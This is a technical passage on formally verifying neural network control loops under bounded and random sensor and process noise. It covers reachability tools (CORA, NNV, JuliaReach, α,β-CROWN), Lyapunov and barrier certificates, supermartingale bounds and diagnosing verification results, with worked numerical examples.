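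The speed at which a face of the box moves depends only on the states on that face, so only the commands for those states matter. Bounding the network separately on each face makes full use of this, but takes n times as many network calculations. Jafarpour and colleagues also tried bounding the network once for the whole box and then evaluating those linear bounds on each face. For a vehicle with four states, this gave boxes nearly as small as separate bounding did, in about the same time as ignoring the faces altogether.

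### The quadrotor test

Everett and colleagues tested their method with noise on a model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. The model has six states, three for position and three for velocity. The network, which has two layers of 32 neurons, sets the pitch, roll and thrust. Sensor error was limited to ±0.001 in every reading, and process noise to ±0.005 in every state. Computing 12 reachable sets, which cover 1.2 seconds of flight, took 4.89 seconds. The boxes contained all the simulated states and were still small enough to be useful at the end of the flight.

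The test compared a run with both kinds of noise to a run with neither, so it doesn't show how much each kind widened the reachable sets. Two more runs, one with only sensor noise and one with only environment noise, would have separated their effects.

The sensor limit applies to each reading, while the process noise limit applies to the quadrotor's rate of change, so the process noise moves a state by at most 0.0005 in a step of 0.1 seconds. An engineer who copies a limit from a continuous-time model into a discrete-time tool has to multiply it by the step length. Forgetting to do so here would make the process noise ten times too large, and the opposite mistake would make it ten times too small.

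### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the backward reachable tube on a grid of states. The calculation needs a function l(x) that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to the edge of the nearest obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the noise can bring about from state x between time t and the end of the run. If V is positive, every allowed sequence of errors is harmless. For a loop with discrete steps, the rule is

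V(x, t) = min{ l(x), lowest V(x_next, t + 1) over all allowed v and w }

The calculation starts at the end of the run, where V equals l, and goes backwards. Lin and colleagues use the continuous-time version, which is a partial differential equation. At each grid point, the slope of V shows which direction brings the state closer to failure, and the solver selects the errors that move the state furthest in that direction.

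Lin and colleagues fix the controller, which determines the command. The only inputs left are v and w, so sensor error becomes an ordinary disturbance of the closed loop.

Finding the worst v at a grid point could still be hard, because the network's output can rise and fall many times within the allowed readings. The solver therefore uses bounds on the command, which the verifier α,β-CROWN computes in advance for every grid point. For a vehicle whose only command is its rate of turn, the worst case is always at one of the two bounds.

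### Why the method can't design the best controller

The method works for a fixed controller because the true state and the error determine the command. For an optimal controller, the best command depends on the information available to the controller, and two different states can produce the same reading.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle that covers offsets from −1 to 1, and it can still move sideways by 0.5. At an offset of 0.7 it can escape to the right, and at −0.7 it can escape to the left. The usual calculation uses the best command for each true state, so it counts both as safe. But if the sensor error can be as large as 0.7, the vehicle may read an offset of 0 in both cases. Whatever it does on that reading, it hits the obstacle from at least one of the two states.

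If the engineer commits to the rule "go left unless the reading is positive", the calculation gives the right answer. The reading from −0.7 is never positive, so the vehicle avoids the obstacle, but the reading from 0.7 may be 0, in which case the vehicle turns into it.

A correct design method would have to track every state consistent with the readings so far, instead of a single state. Lin and colleagues leave such a method to future work. Until then, an engineer can verify many fixed controllers and keep the best, as the team did with the taxiing aircraft's gains.

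### The rover in the dark

Lin and colleagues applied the method to their lunar rover, using α,β-CROWN to compute the command ranges. The rover drives at 1 m/s among round obstacles in a 20 by 10 m area. Because its error bounds grow during the five seconds in the dark, they included time as the fourth dimension of the grid, with 100 points along each dimension. Checking the network at all 100 million grid points took about 30 minutes on a graphics card, and solving for V took another 20 seconds.

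Lin and colleagues verified two controllers, one that plans several steps ahead and stores its commands in a table, and a neural network trained to imitate it. The network had larger unsafe sets at every time horizon, which they attribute partly to imperfect imitation and partly to loose bounds from the verifier, though they don't separate the two effects. For the table controller, they could find the exact range of commands by looking up every entry that an allowed misreading could select. The unsafe states they found for it therefore came with actual sequences of errors that cause a collision.

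This is also the controller on which the 10,000 random runs per state missed many unsafe starts. A likely reason is that the simulation drew errors uniformly from the allowed range, whereas a collision may need errors that push the rover the same way for several seconds.

Unlike set-based methods, a grid leaves gaps between its points. The command range at each point covers only misreadings from that point, and the points here are 0.2 m apart in one direction. The solver also approximates the slope of V from neighbouring points. Lin and colleagues call their result sound. This is true of the equation they solve, but a strict proof would also need bounds on these numerical errors. Widening each box of readings by half a grid cell makes the command ranges cover the states between points. Repeating the calculation on a finer grid gives some indication of the remaining error.

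### Comparison with a set-based tool

Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that propagates sets. The rover now faced one obstacle with a radius of 1 m and used a new network with two layers of 128 neurons. The sensor error was at most 0.5 m in each coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading throughout. To make NNV work backwards, they ran the rover's equations in reverse from the obstacle. They cut the obstacle into 100 slices by heading and enclosed each set in a box after every step.

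| Time horizon | Unsafe volume, Lin and colleagues | Unsafe volume, NNV | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The volumes are in square metres times radians, because the state includes the heading. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. The grid method took about 17 seconds for the command ranges and 10 seconds for the solution, on one graphics card. The times are hard to compare because the hardware differs, but the volumes don't depend on the hardware.

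Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to errors that compound when a tool has to enclose a curved set in a simple shape at each step. However, all the volumes include the obstacle, which takes up π × 2π, or about 19.7. Subtracting it from both volumes gives the last column, where NNV's excess is already large after half a second and doesn't grow. The compounding may still be real, since both volumes increase quickly, but the published ratios rise mainly because the obstacle makes up a shrinking share of the total.

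The result also depends on how Lin and colleagues configured NNV. When NNV tracked each set separately, without the boxes, the ratio after one second fell from 2.4 to 2.0. That setting became impractical for longer horizons because the number of sets grew exponentially.

### Backward sets for failures and for goals

With noise, the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, so the set of states a backward method should compute depends on what an engineer wants to prove. To prove that a system avoids failure, the engineer needs a set that includes every state from which some noise could lead to failure. To prove that a system reaches a goal, the engineer needs a set that contains only states from which the system will reach the goal under any possible noise.

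In the one-state loop with process noise of up to 0.2, suppose the goal is to be within 0.3 of the target after one step. Starting states within 0.5 of the target always reach the goal. Those between 0.5 and 1.25 away reach it only if the noise is favourable, so it would be unsound to use the whole set within 1.25 to prove that the controller reaches the goal.

Akinwande and colleagues compute both kinds of set, for plants with noise on the next state only, and combine them with a forward calculation. If the forward set lies inside the "must" set for the goal when the forward and backward calculations meet, every run reaches the goal. For the unicycle benchmark, forward analysis alone took between 19 and 49 minutes, depending on the size of the network. The combined method took between 9 and 13 minutes for both the goal and the obstacle. For a rotating rigid body with six states, the combined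 method was faster than forward analysis alone at proving avoidance but slower at proving that every run reaches the goal.

### Entering noise in current tools

Most tools have a clear place for process noise, but fewer have one for sensor error.

For linear plants, CORA has separate terms for a disturbance w on the state and sensor noise v on the output. For nonlinear plants, an engineer can enter process noise as an uncertain input, which CORA's *Manual* (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues) lists as a supported feature. CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) covers loops controlled by a neural network. Noise on the plant's output affects such a loop only if the network reads that output instead of the state, so the engineer should check which one it reads.

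In JuliaReach's code for the unicycle, the disturbance is a fifth state with a starting range of ±0.0001, which makes it a fixed bias. The description of a closed loop on JuliaHub has no field for noise, but has one for a function that prepares the network's input. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* uses this function to combine the car's set speed and time gap with readings computed from the state. An engineer could use the same function to add a box of sensor errors to the readings, which would let the error change at every control period.

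NNV has a similar gap between plant and network. NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems* lists classes for linear, nonlinear and switching plants, and NNV's *Control Systems* describes a map that sends chosen plant outputs to the controller. The command that creates a nonlinear plant takes the number of states and inputs, the equations, two time steps and an output matrix, but no noise limits. But Lin and colleagues ran NNV with sensor error, so a user can add it.

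The tool immrax builds on Jafarpour and colleagues' method and accepts w as an input to the plant. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials with an error interval. It verified the unicycle with its small disturbance in 10.5 seconds, but Sasaki and colleagues mention no input for sensor error.

### Adding sensor error without a field for it

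Any discrete-time tool that accepts process noise can also represent sensor error exactly. The engineer makes v an extra state and changes two things:

- The network's first layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Since W(x + v) = Wx + Wv, a network with a second copy of W for the new inputs gives the same command as the original network with a noisy reading.
- The new state follows the rule v_next = w_v, where w_v is process noise with the limits of the sensor error. The sensor error therefore takes a new value at every step. Its starting range has the same limits.

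In the vehicle example, this gives the correct half-widths of 0.165 and 0.11. It adds one state for each noisy sensor channel. If the engineer writes v_next = v instead, the error becomes a fixed bias.

In continuous-time tools that hold the command between readings, the extra state has to stay constant during each control period and return to its full range at the start of the next. If the tool can't do this automatically, the engineer can run it one period at a time. Widening the set by hand before passing it to the network is simpler and also sound, but it may lose the link between state and command. Converting the sensor noise to process noise works with any tool, with the losses that come from using one noise set for every state.

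The vehicle example is a quick test of an encoding because its half-widths after one second are known. The engineer enters the plant without process noise, the linear controller as a one-layer network, and a sensor error of up to 0.05. If the tool returns half-widths of 0.13 and 0.04, it has left out the error, and the proof would not apply to a real sensor. If it returns about 0.305 and 0.31, it has included the error but dropped the link. The test doesn't suit immrax, which treats the network as reacting continuously and so models a different loop.

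### Cost as the number of states grows

A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million points for three states and a trillion for six. At the rover study's speed of about 55,000 network checks per second, checking the six-state grid would take around 210 days, and storing one copy of V would need about four terabytes. Lin and colleagues suggest using learned approximations of V for larger systems.

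Sensor error alone doesn't add dimensions to the grid, because the solver finds the worst error separately at each point. A drifting error does add dimensions if its size depends on time, and so does an observer with internal variables. With three noisy channels, encoding v as extra states would increase the rover's grid from three dimensions to six.

Methods that propagate sets avoid the grid. A box in six dimensions has 12 faces, so Everett and colleagues' method solves 12 linear programs per step. The time needed to bound the network depends more on the network's size than on the plant. Jafarpour and colleagues give the time for the usual linear relaxation as proportional to k²N³ for k layers of N neurons, so doubling N multiplies the time by about eight.

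| Calculation | States | Noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, rover with one obstacle | 3 | Sensor | 27 seconds, one graphics card |
| NNV, same rover | 3 | Sensor | 15 minutes, 24 processor cores |
| Lin and colleagues, rover in the dark | 3, plus time | Sensor, growing | 30 minutes, one graphics card |
| Everett and colleagues, quadrotor, 12 steps | 6 | Both | 4.89 seconds, one laptop processor |
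| CORA, larger quadrotor, 50 steps | 12 | None | 33 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach, same quadrotor | 12 | None | 58 minutes |

Set propagation gives loose bounds, and tightening them by splitting the starting set brings back the exponential growth. For the quadrotor with 12 states in Sasaki and colleagues' competition, CROWN-Reach split the starting box into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach finished in 9.5 seconds without an answer. It could prove the requirement only for a starting box with sides a hundredth as long. Because six of the states are uncertain, that box has a trillionth of the volume. CORA verified the requirement for the full box in 33 seconds, so the choice of set representation can matter more than the number of states.

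The number of control steps also matters. Balancing a pole on a cart involves only four states, but the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run takes 500 steps. CORA needed 227 seconds for this benchmark, even with the reduced starting box, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because the steps are so frequent. Sensor error would probably make such a benchmark even harder, because it enlarges the reachable set at every step.

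## Certificates for unlimited time under worst-case and random noise

Unlike reachable sets, a certificate can cover unlimited time. It is a function of the state that decreases in one step from every state in a region, so it keeps decreasing for as long as the loop runs. With noise, the function must decrease for every error in the noise set, which no function can do close to the target.

### The Lyapunov condition with noise

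A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a loop with both kinds of noise, the condition is

V(f(x, π(x + v)) + w) < V(x) for all allowed v and w

The verifier has to cover three variables: x, v and w. The network receives x + v, but V takes the true state on both sides.

In the one-state loop, x_next = 1.2x − sat(k(x + v)) + w, a simple choice is V = x², which falls whenever the next state is closer to zero. With k = 1 and process noise of up to 0.2, the condition holds for |x| between 0.25, the edge of the residual set found earlier, and 4, the edge of the verified region. With sensor error of up to 0.2 instead, it holds between 0.25 and 5, and with both kinds of noise, between 0.5 and 4.

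In discrete time, the proof also needs to show that the state can't jump out of the inner region. With k = 1.6 and a sensor error of up to 0.2, V falls everywhere between 0.455 and 5. But a state at 0.425 can jump to 0.49 in one step, so the loop doesn't stay within 0.455. The residual set given by the decrease condition alone is therefore too small. The set ±0.49 works because every state in it leads to another state in it.

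If the noise shrinks to zero at the target, the residual set disappears. For example, process noise of up to 0.1|x| gives a worst next distance of 0.3|x| near the target, so V falls to zero. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) considers disturbances whose limits depend on the state in this way, and describes training and verification as significantly more demanding when V must fall under every allowed disturbance.

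A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. In discrete time, the condition is

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for all allowed v and w

with γ between 0 and 1. With k = 1 and process noise of up to 0.2, h = 4 − |x| satisfies this for γ = 0.05. The noise can hold the state at exactly 4 forever, which the barrier condition allows and the Lyapunov condition doesn't.

### Putting the question to a verifier that accepts only boxes

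The verifier α,β-CROWN checks a statement over a box, but the region where V is below some level usually has curved edges. Checking the decrease over a whole surrounding box often fails in the corners, where nobody needs it. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition so that it can hold everywhere in the box. Combining their discrete-time condition with the inner level from their continuous-time one, and adding noise, gives a query in which every combination of x, v and w must satisfy at least one of these:

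- V(x) is below the inner level.
- V(x) is above the outer level.
- V falls, and the next state is still in the box.

A second query checks that the inner region leads back into itself.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the discrete-time form without noise. Its example is a plant with two states, each between −1 and 1, that moves a tenth of the way to the target at each step. Earlier methods used only level sets of V that fit entirely inside this box, so with V equal to the squared distance they could certify a disc of area 3.14. The new form certifies the whole box, which has an area of 4.

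Li and colleagues also give a theorem for bounded disturbances. It requires

V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where κ is a fixed rate of decrease and ψ(w) is the most that the disturbance may add. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, the loop stays in any region V ≤ ρ where this holds, provided that ρ is at least ν/κ and the next state stays in the box. In their version the network reads the exact state, but the argument only uses the map from state and disturbance to next state. An engineer can therefore include v as part of the disturbance and feed the network x + v.

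The guaranteed bound on the state depends on κ. In the one-state loop with k = 1 and process noise, κ = 0.8 and ψ(w) = 1.25w² work for states within 1 of the target. Then ν = 0.05 and ν/κ = 0.0625 = 0.25², so the state settles within 0.25 of the target, which is exactly the residual set. With κ = 0.5, the best possible ψ gives a bound of 0.29. If one κ has to cover the whole region out to 3.9, where the state barely shrinks, the best bound is about 1.8. Using one query for the outer region and another near the target avoids this loss.

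### What the extra variables cost

If a plant has four states and a noisy sensor for each, halving every input gives 256 boxes, compared with 16 without sensor noise. Process noise in all four states raises this to 4,096. However, the tool doesn't have to split every input. Under one of its splitting rules, it splits the input with the largest product of width and effect on the bound, so it rarely splits a narrow noise interval until the state boxes are small too.

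Process noise often needs no splitting. If it is added to the next state and V is convex, as x² is, the worst w lies at a corner of its box, so the engineer only has to check the corners. Sensor error, however, passes through the network, so the verifier has to bound the network's output over the error's whole interval.

Training also affects verification time. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model trained on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

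In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) put the state, the modelling error and the disturbance into one query. They required the loop to stay in its region and to limit how strongly disturbances affect a chosen output. The regions they certified with α,β-CROWN were up to 78 times as large as those from a method that replaces every nonlinearity, including those in the network, with quadratic bounds. They also trained the controller and the certificate to enlarge the region, so the verifier probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

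### Barrier functions for a controller that misreads the state

A barrier function can also correct a network while it runs. A safety filter changes the network's command as little as possible to meet the barrier condition, so the proof concerns the filter, and the network can be anything. In continuous time, if the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the condition at the true state is

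a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0

Here b(x) is the effect of one unit of command on the rate at which h changes. a(x) is the rate at which h changes without a command, plus the rate of decline that the designer allows at that distance from the edge.

The filter knows only the reading y = x + v. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, proposed a stricter condition:

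a(y) + b(y)u ≥ ε(L_a + L_b|u|)

The reading is at most ε from the true state, and L_a and L_b limit how fast a and b change with the state. The right side is the largest amount by which the error can reduce the left side, so a command that meets this condition is safe at the true state. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the idea with a method for constructing safe regions and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

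The term with |u| can make the condition impossible to meet. A stronger command helps only where the size of b(y) exceeds εL_b. Elsewhere, each extra unit of command adds more uncertainty than safety, so the plant has to be safe without any command. The region where a stronger command doesn't help grows with ε, so a barrier function that works with a perfect sensor may have no measurement-robust version.

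Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, show that the condition can fail even when a safe command exists. Their plant has one state, which should stay between −1 and 1:

x' = x(x² − 1.1025) + (1 − x²)u

The barrier function is h = 1 − x². The reading is 1, and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At this reading, b is zero and a is 0.205, but the error could subtract about 0.34 even when the command is zero, so no command can meet the measurement-robust condition.

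The command u = 2 nevertheless meets the original condition at every possible state. At 1.05 it pushes the state back towards the safe set. At 0.95 it pushes the state outwards, but the plant's own inward motion almost cancels this. The command fails the measurement-robust condition because that condition combines the worst a from one state with the worst b from another.

An engineer who only wants to check a given network can avoid the problem by verifying that a(x) + b(x)π(x + v) ≥ 0 over a box of states x and errors v. This check uses the same x in a, b and the command u = π(x + v).

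### Three ways around the missing barrier function

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treat the misreading as an error in the command, which is at most Lε if L is the filter's steepness. They require

a(y) + b(y)u ≥ γ₁|b(y)| + γ₂|b(y)|²

The right side is zero wherever the command has no effect, so if commands are unlimited, this condition can be met whenever the ordinary one can. The filter doesn't require a value for ε. As long as Lε is at most γ₁, the loop stays in the original safe set. If Lε exceeds γ₁, the guarantee covers a larger set. For example, if the allowed rate of decline equals h, and γ₁ and γ₂ are both 1, h can fall to −0.0625 when Lε is 1.5.

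Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't always help, because they make the filter steeper, which increases L, and can make it too cautious. In a simulation of a robot in a corridor, an ordinary barrier filter let the robot leave the corridor when errors were as small as 0.1. With γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot stayed near the middle instead of following its planned path.

Tan and colleagues keep a and b linked. For each reading, they construct a convex shape containing every pair (a, b) that the possible states can produce, then look for a command that is safe for every pair in the shape. Using the smallest such shape rules out no command that is safe for all the original pairs, because the condition is linear in a and b. The search becomes a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step.

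This can still be too strict when an obstacle is straight ahead and the possible states call for opposite turns. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) therefore takes the worst a over all possible states but uses b only at the reading, which lets the filter commit to one side. A quick calculation then checks whether the chosen command is safe for every possible state. If the check fails, the command may still be safe, but there is no proof.

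They also trained a network to replace the search for the worst *a*, then adjusted it on simulated runs to make it less cautious. They tested each filter in 1,000 runs on a quadrotor with 12 states that had to fly around an obstacle. The table gives the results at a noise level of 0.3, which in their simpler test means position errors of up to 0.3 m.

| Filter | Collisions or other violations | Runs that timed out | Time per step |
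|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Tan and colleagues | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Rober and colleagues, worst a | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Rober and colleagues, learned | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The learned filter has no guarantee. In its training and in these tests, the error stayed constant during each run, so the results don't cover errors that change from step to step. The version that uses the worst a isn't always better than Tan and colleagues' method. In the one-state example above, the worst a is −0.1025 and b at the reading is zero, so no command meets this version's condition, although u = 2 is safe.

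### Certificates that include an estimator

If a controller uses an observer, the next state depends on the estimate as well as the true state, so a function of the true state alone can't be a certificate. Yang and colleagues use a Lyapunov function V(x, e), where x is the true state and e is the estimate minus x. Both the controller and the observer are neural networks, and the verifier checks them together with the plant. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the same set-up. This set-up adds a second network to the query and doubles the number of state variables if the observer estimates every state.

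Yang and colleagues were the first to certify neural controllers and observers together for general nonlinear plants. One of their systems is a pendulum whose sensor measures only the angle and whose motor can supply at most a third of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. However, they allow uncertainty only in the starting state and the first estimate. They assume the sensor is exact, so the estimation error e can shrink to zero.

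Adding sensor error leaves a residual set in both variables. Suppose the controller in the one-state loop uses an estimate x̂ instead of the reading, with k = 1 and no process noise. The observer predicts the next state from its estimate and adds the difference between the latest reading and that estimate. While the command isn't clipped, the loop follows

x_next = 0.2x − e
e_next = 0.2e + v

With sensor errors of up to 0.2, e can reach 0.25 and x can reach 0.31. A suitable certificate is V = max(|x|, 1.3|e|), which decreases whenever its value is between 0.325 and 0.56. Above 0.56, the command may be clipped, and the equations no longer apply. A controller that used the reading directly would keep x within 0.25. The observer does worse because its estimate relies on the previous reading and it can't average out errors that are always in the same direction.

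An engineer can also certify the two parts separately, by proving a limit on e and then using that limit as the sensor error in a proof about the controller. In this example the result is the same, 0.25/0.8 ≈ 0.31. In general, separate proofs can be less precise because they allow combinations of state and estimation error that never occur together. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) takes the separate approach, training an observer together with a certificate that limits how much disturbances affect the estimate. A controller's existing certificate then stays valid if it tolerates an estimation error of that size.

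To certify a neural network observer, *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a quadratic Lyapunov function for the estimation error, but the resulting matrix inequality is extremely difficult to solve for large networks.

### From every error to the average error

If the noise is random, V can rise in some steps, as long as it falls on average:

E[V(x_next)] < V(x)

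Here E is the average over the noise in the next step. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale. To show that a system probably reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe region, V must satisfy four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 at every allowed start.
- It is at least β everywhere in the unsafe region.
- It falls on average everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe region.

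If runs enter the unsafe region with probability p, they contribute at least pβ to the average of V. This average can't exceed its starting value of 1, so p is at most 1/β. The system also can't stay outside both the goal and the unsafe region forever, because V would keep falling on average and eventually become negative, which is impossible. The system therefore reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − 1/β. To prove a success rate of 95%, β must be 20.

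In the one-state loop with k = 1 and process noise of up to 0.2, worst-case verification proves nothing for starts between 4 and 5. Suppose instead that the noise is uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2 and independent at each step. The goal is to get within 4 of the target, where the worst-case proof applies, without reaching the unsafe region, which begins at 5.

A simple certificate is V = x − 3.6. The state can't fall below 3.6 in the step that reaches the goal, so V is never negative. The average next state is 1.2x − 1, which is less than x when x is below 5. From 4.5, V starts at 0.9, and it is at least 1.4 in the unsafe region. Dividing V by 0.9 makes it 1 at the start and gives β = 1.4/0.9, so the loop succeeds with probability at least 35.7%.

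The choice of V greatly affects the guarantee. With V = e^(9x), the average of V falls only where x is below 4.73, so the unsafe region has to begin there, but the guaranteed probability rises to 87%. The true probability is above 98%, so a low guaranteed probability may mean only that V is a poor choice.

### Recent results for random noise in the plant

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train such certificates for plants in continuous time. They divide the state space into cells and use bounds on the network to measure how far each cell could be from meeting the conditions. Training reduces the total violation, and a total of zero proves the certificate for every state. They can train the controller at the same time.

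This method worked for systems with up to five state variables. For systems with at least ten, random samples of states replace the cells. The result is weaker because it shows, with high confidence, only that the conditions hold outside a small part of the state space. The conditions may fail in that part, and a run may pass through it, so the success probability isn't proved in the same sense as for the smaller systems.

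Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, prove that a system that starts at x₀ stays in the region V < c and settles at the target with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. If V is the squared distance to the target, this probability is at least 75% for a system that starts halfway to the region's edge. The theorem assumes that the noise vanishes at the target, so it does not cover a steady wind or a sensor that is still noisy there.

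Both methods put the randomness in the plant. The controller in Kong and colleagues' equations receives the exact state, and Su and colleagues analyse a plant with no separate sensor. Proofs from these methods therefore don't cover random errors in the network's input unless someone adds those errors to the model.

### Random errors in the network's input

With random sensor error, the condition becomes

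E[V(f(x, π(x + v)))] < V(x)

where E is now the average over v. With process noise, the verifier has to bound the network only at x, and if V is quadratic, the average over w has a simple formula. With sensor noise, it has to average over everything the network might output for readings near x.

Sensor errors that average zero don't generally cancel in a network's output. In the one-state loop with k = 1 and a true state of 1, suppose the sensor error is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. A negative error reduces the command, but a positive error can't increase it because the command is already at its limit. The average command is therefore 0.95. Putting the average reading, 1, into the network would overestimate it.

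One sound approach is to divide the noise set into intervals, bound the network's output on each, and weight the bounds by probability. In this example, the average command is between 0.9 and 1 with two equal intervals, and between 0.925 and 0.975 with four. The verifier has to repeat this for every cell of the state space, so the number of output bounds it computes is the number of cells times the number of noise intervals.

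The condition also assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones. If a filter makes the errors drift slowly, the average next value of V depends on the current error as well as the state. The engineer then has to include the error as an extra state variable and find a certificate V(x, v).

Continuous time adds another difficulty. The usual random disturbance is white noise, which has no finite value at any single instant, so a nonlinear network can't take it as an input. The engineer has to either model the sensor as taking readings at intervals or add a filter that smooths the noise.

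### When a probability is the weaker claim

If the noise is bounded and a worst-case proof succeeds, the proof is a stronger claim than a probability for the same control loop, although the probability describes typical behaviour more accurately.

The worst-case and random-noise results can differ widely. Near the target, the one-state loop with k = 1 and process noise follows x_next = 0.2x + w. If w is uniform between −0.2 and 0.2 and independent at each step, its variance is 0.0133. The variance of x then settles at 0.0133/(1 − 0.04) = 0.0139, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.12, while the worst-case distance from the target is 0.25. The state is more than 0.2 from the target in about 5% of steps and more than 0.24 in about 0.035%.

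These figures change if the errors aren't independent. Suppose w has the same distribution but keeps one value for the whole run. The state then settles at 1.25w, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across runs. In 20% of runs, it settles more than 0.2 from the target. The worst-case limit of 0.25 holds for both independent and constant errors.

A probability may be the only claim available when some allowed sequence of errors causes a failure, as for the starts between 4 and 5. It is also the only one available for Gaussian noise in the plant, which is unbounded. Even a probability may not give a useful guarantee for unlimited time. If the gusts are Gaussian and independent, each step gives the one-state loop at least some small, fixed chance of passing 5, so it is certain to do so eventually.

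The engineer can instead bound the probability that the state moves more than 5 from the target within a fixed number of steps. If the Gaussian noise has the same variance of 0.0133, x² rises by at most that amount per step on average while the state is within 5 of the target. If the state starts at the target, the probability that it passes 5 within T steps is therefore at most 0.0133T/25. This bound is 5.3% for 100 steps and uninformative from 1,875 steps on. The true probability over 100 steps is far smaller, and a V that grows faster than x² would give a better bound.

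Gaussian sensor error is less dangerous than gusts in this loop because the command can't exceed 1, however wrong the reading is. A single gust could push the state from the target past 5, but misreadings would need at least four steps to do it. A network with unlimited output doesn't have this protection.

A third option is a worst-case calculation with limits that hold only with a stated probability. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, set a conformal limit on an estimator's error over whole runs. They then use a form of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find commands that are safe for every error within the limit. Because the limit applies only at the sampling times, they widen it between samples according to how fast the error can grow.

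The true state then stays safe with at least the probability chosen for the limit, if the assumed bounds on the estimator and on the error's growth are correct. The guarantee covers only the length of the calibration runs, so a limit calibrated on 20-second runs guarantees nothing after 20 seconds, even if the barrier condition would hold forever under a fixed error bound.

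## Finding out why a verified region is too small or too large

A verified region may be small because the control loop really fails outside it, because the computed bounds are loose, or because the noise set includes errors that never occur. Retraining the controller is the obvious remedy only in the first case, so the engineer should find the cause before changing anything.

### Looking for a real failure

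The first step is to search for a failing run, because no tighter computation can verify a starting state from which the model fails. CORA begins by simulating random runs, as Sasaki and colleagues describe. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, because simulation alone isn't sound. The corners of the starting box are a good place to look. JuliaReach disproved the requirements for a double pendulum and an airplane by starting every uncertain state variable at its highest value, which led to violations within 18 and 7 control periods, respectively.

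Neither benchmark contains noise. With sensor error, the search also has to choose the errors, and random errors can miss many unsafe starts, as they did for the lunar rover. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to choose them. This network takes the true state as input, outputs an error within the limits, and receives the negative of the controller's reward. Training it doesn't require the controller's weights. On two simulated running robots, it made the robot run the wrong way, where an earlier attack had made it stop.

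If the search finds a failure, the engineer should check whether real sensors and gusts could produce the errors the search used. If it finds none, the cause is still unknown.

### Switching the noise on and off

The next step is to run the verification with no noise, with sensor error v alone, with process noise w alone and with both, keeping all other settings the same.

If the region is small even without noise, the cause is the controller or the verification computation. If sensor error alone shrinks it, either the network reacts strongly to misreadings or the wider range of readings has loosened the computed bounds on its output. If process noise alone shrinks it, the actuators may be too weak for the gusts, and a better sensor won't help. If the region shrinks only when both are present, their combined effect may be more than the controller can correct.

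These runs can also reveal noise that the engineer has counted twice. This happens easily when someone moves from a tool that doesn't model sensor error to one that does, and forgets to remove the converted sensor error from w. It can also happen when the engineer estimates w by comparing each recorded state with the model's prediction from the previous one. If the recording contains sensor readings instead of true states, the difference also includes sensor error.

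In the one-state loop x_next = 1.2x − sat(x + v) + w, suppose gusts w reach 0.1 and sensor errors v reach 0.2. The difference between a reading and its prediction is w + v_next − 1.2v, which can reach 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.54. An engineer who enters 0.54 as process noise and adds the sensor error separately gets the results in the last column.

| Noise in the run | Safe starts, correct limits | Safe starts, w estimated from readings |
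|---|---|---|
| None | ±5 | ±5 |
| Sensor error only | ±5 | ±5 |
| Process noise only | ±4.5 | ±2.3 |
| Both | ±4.5 | ±2.3 |

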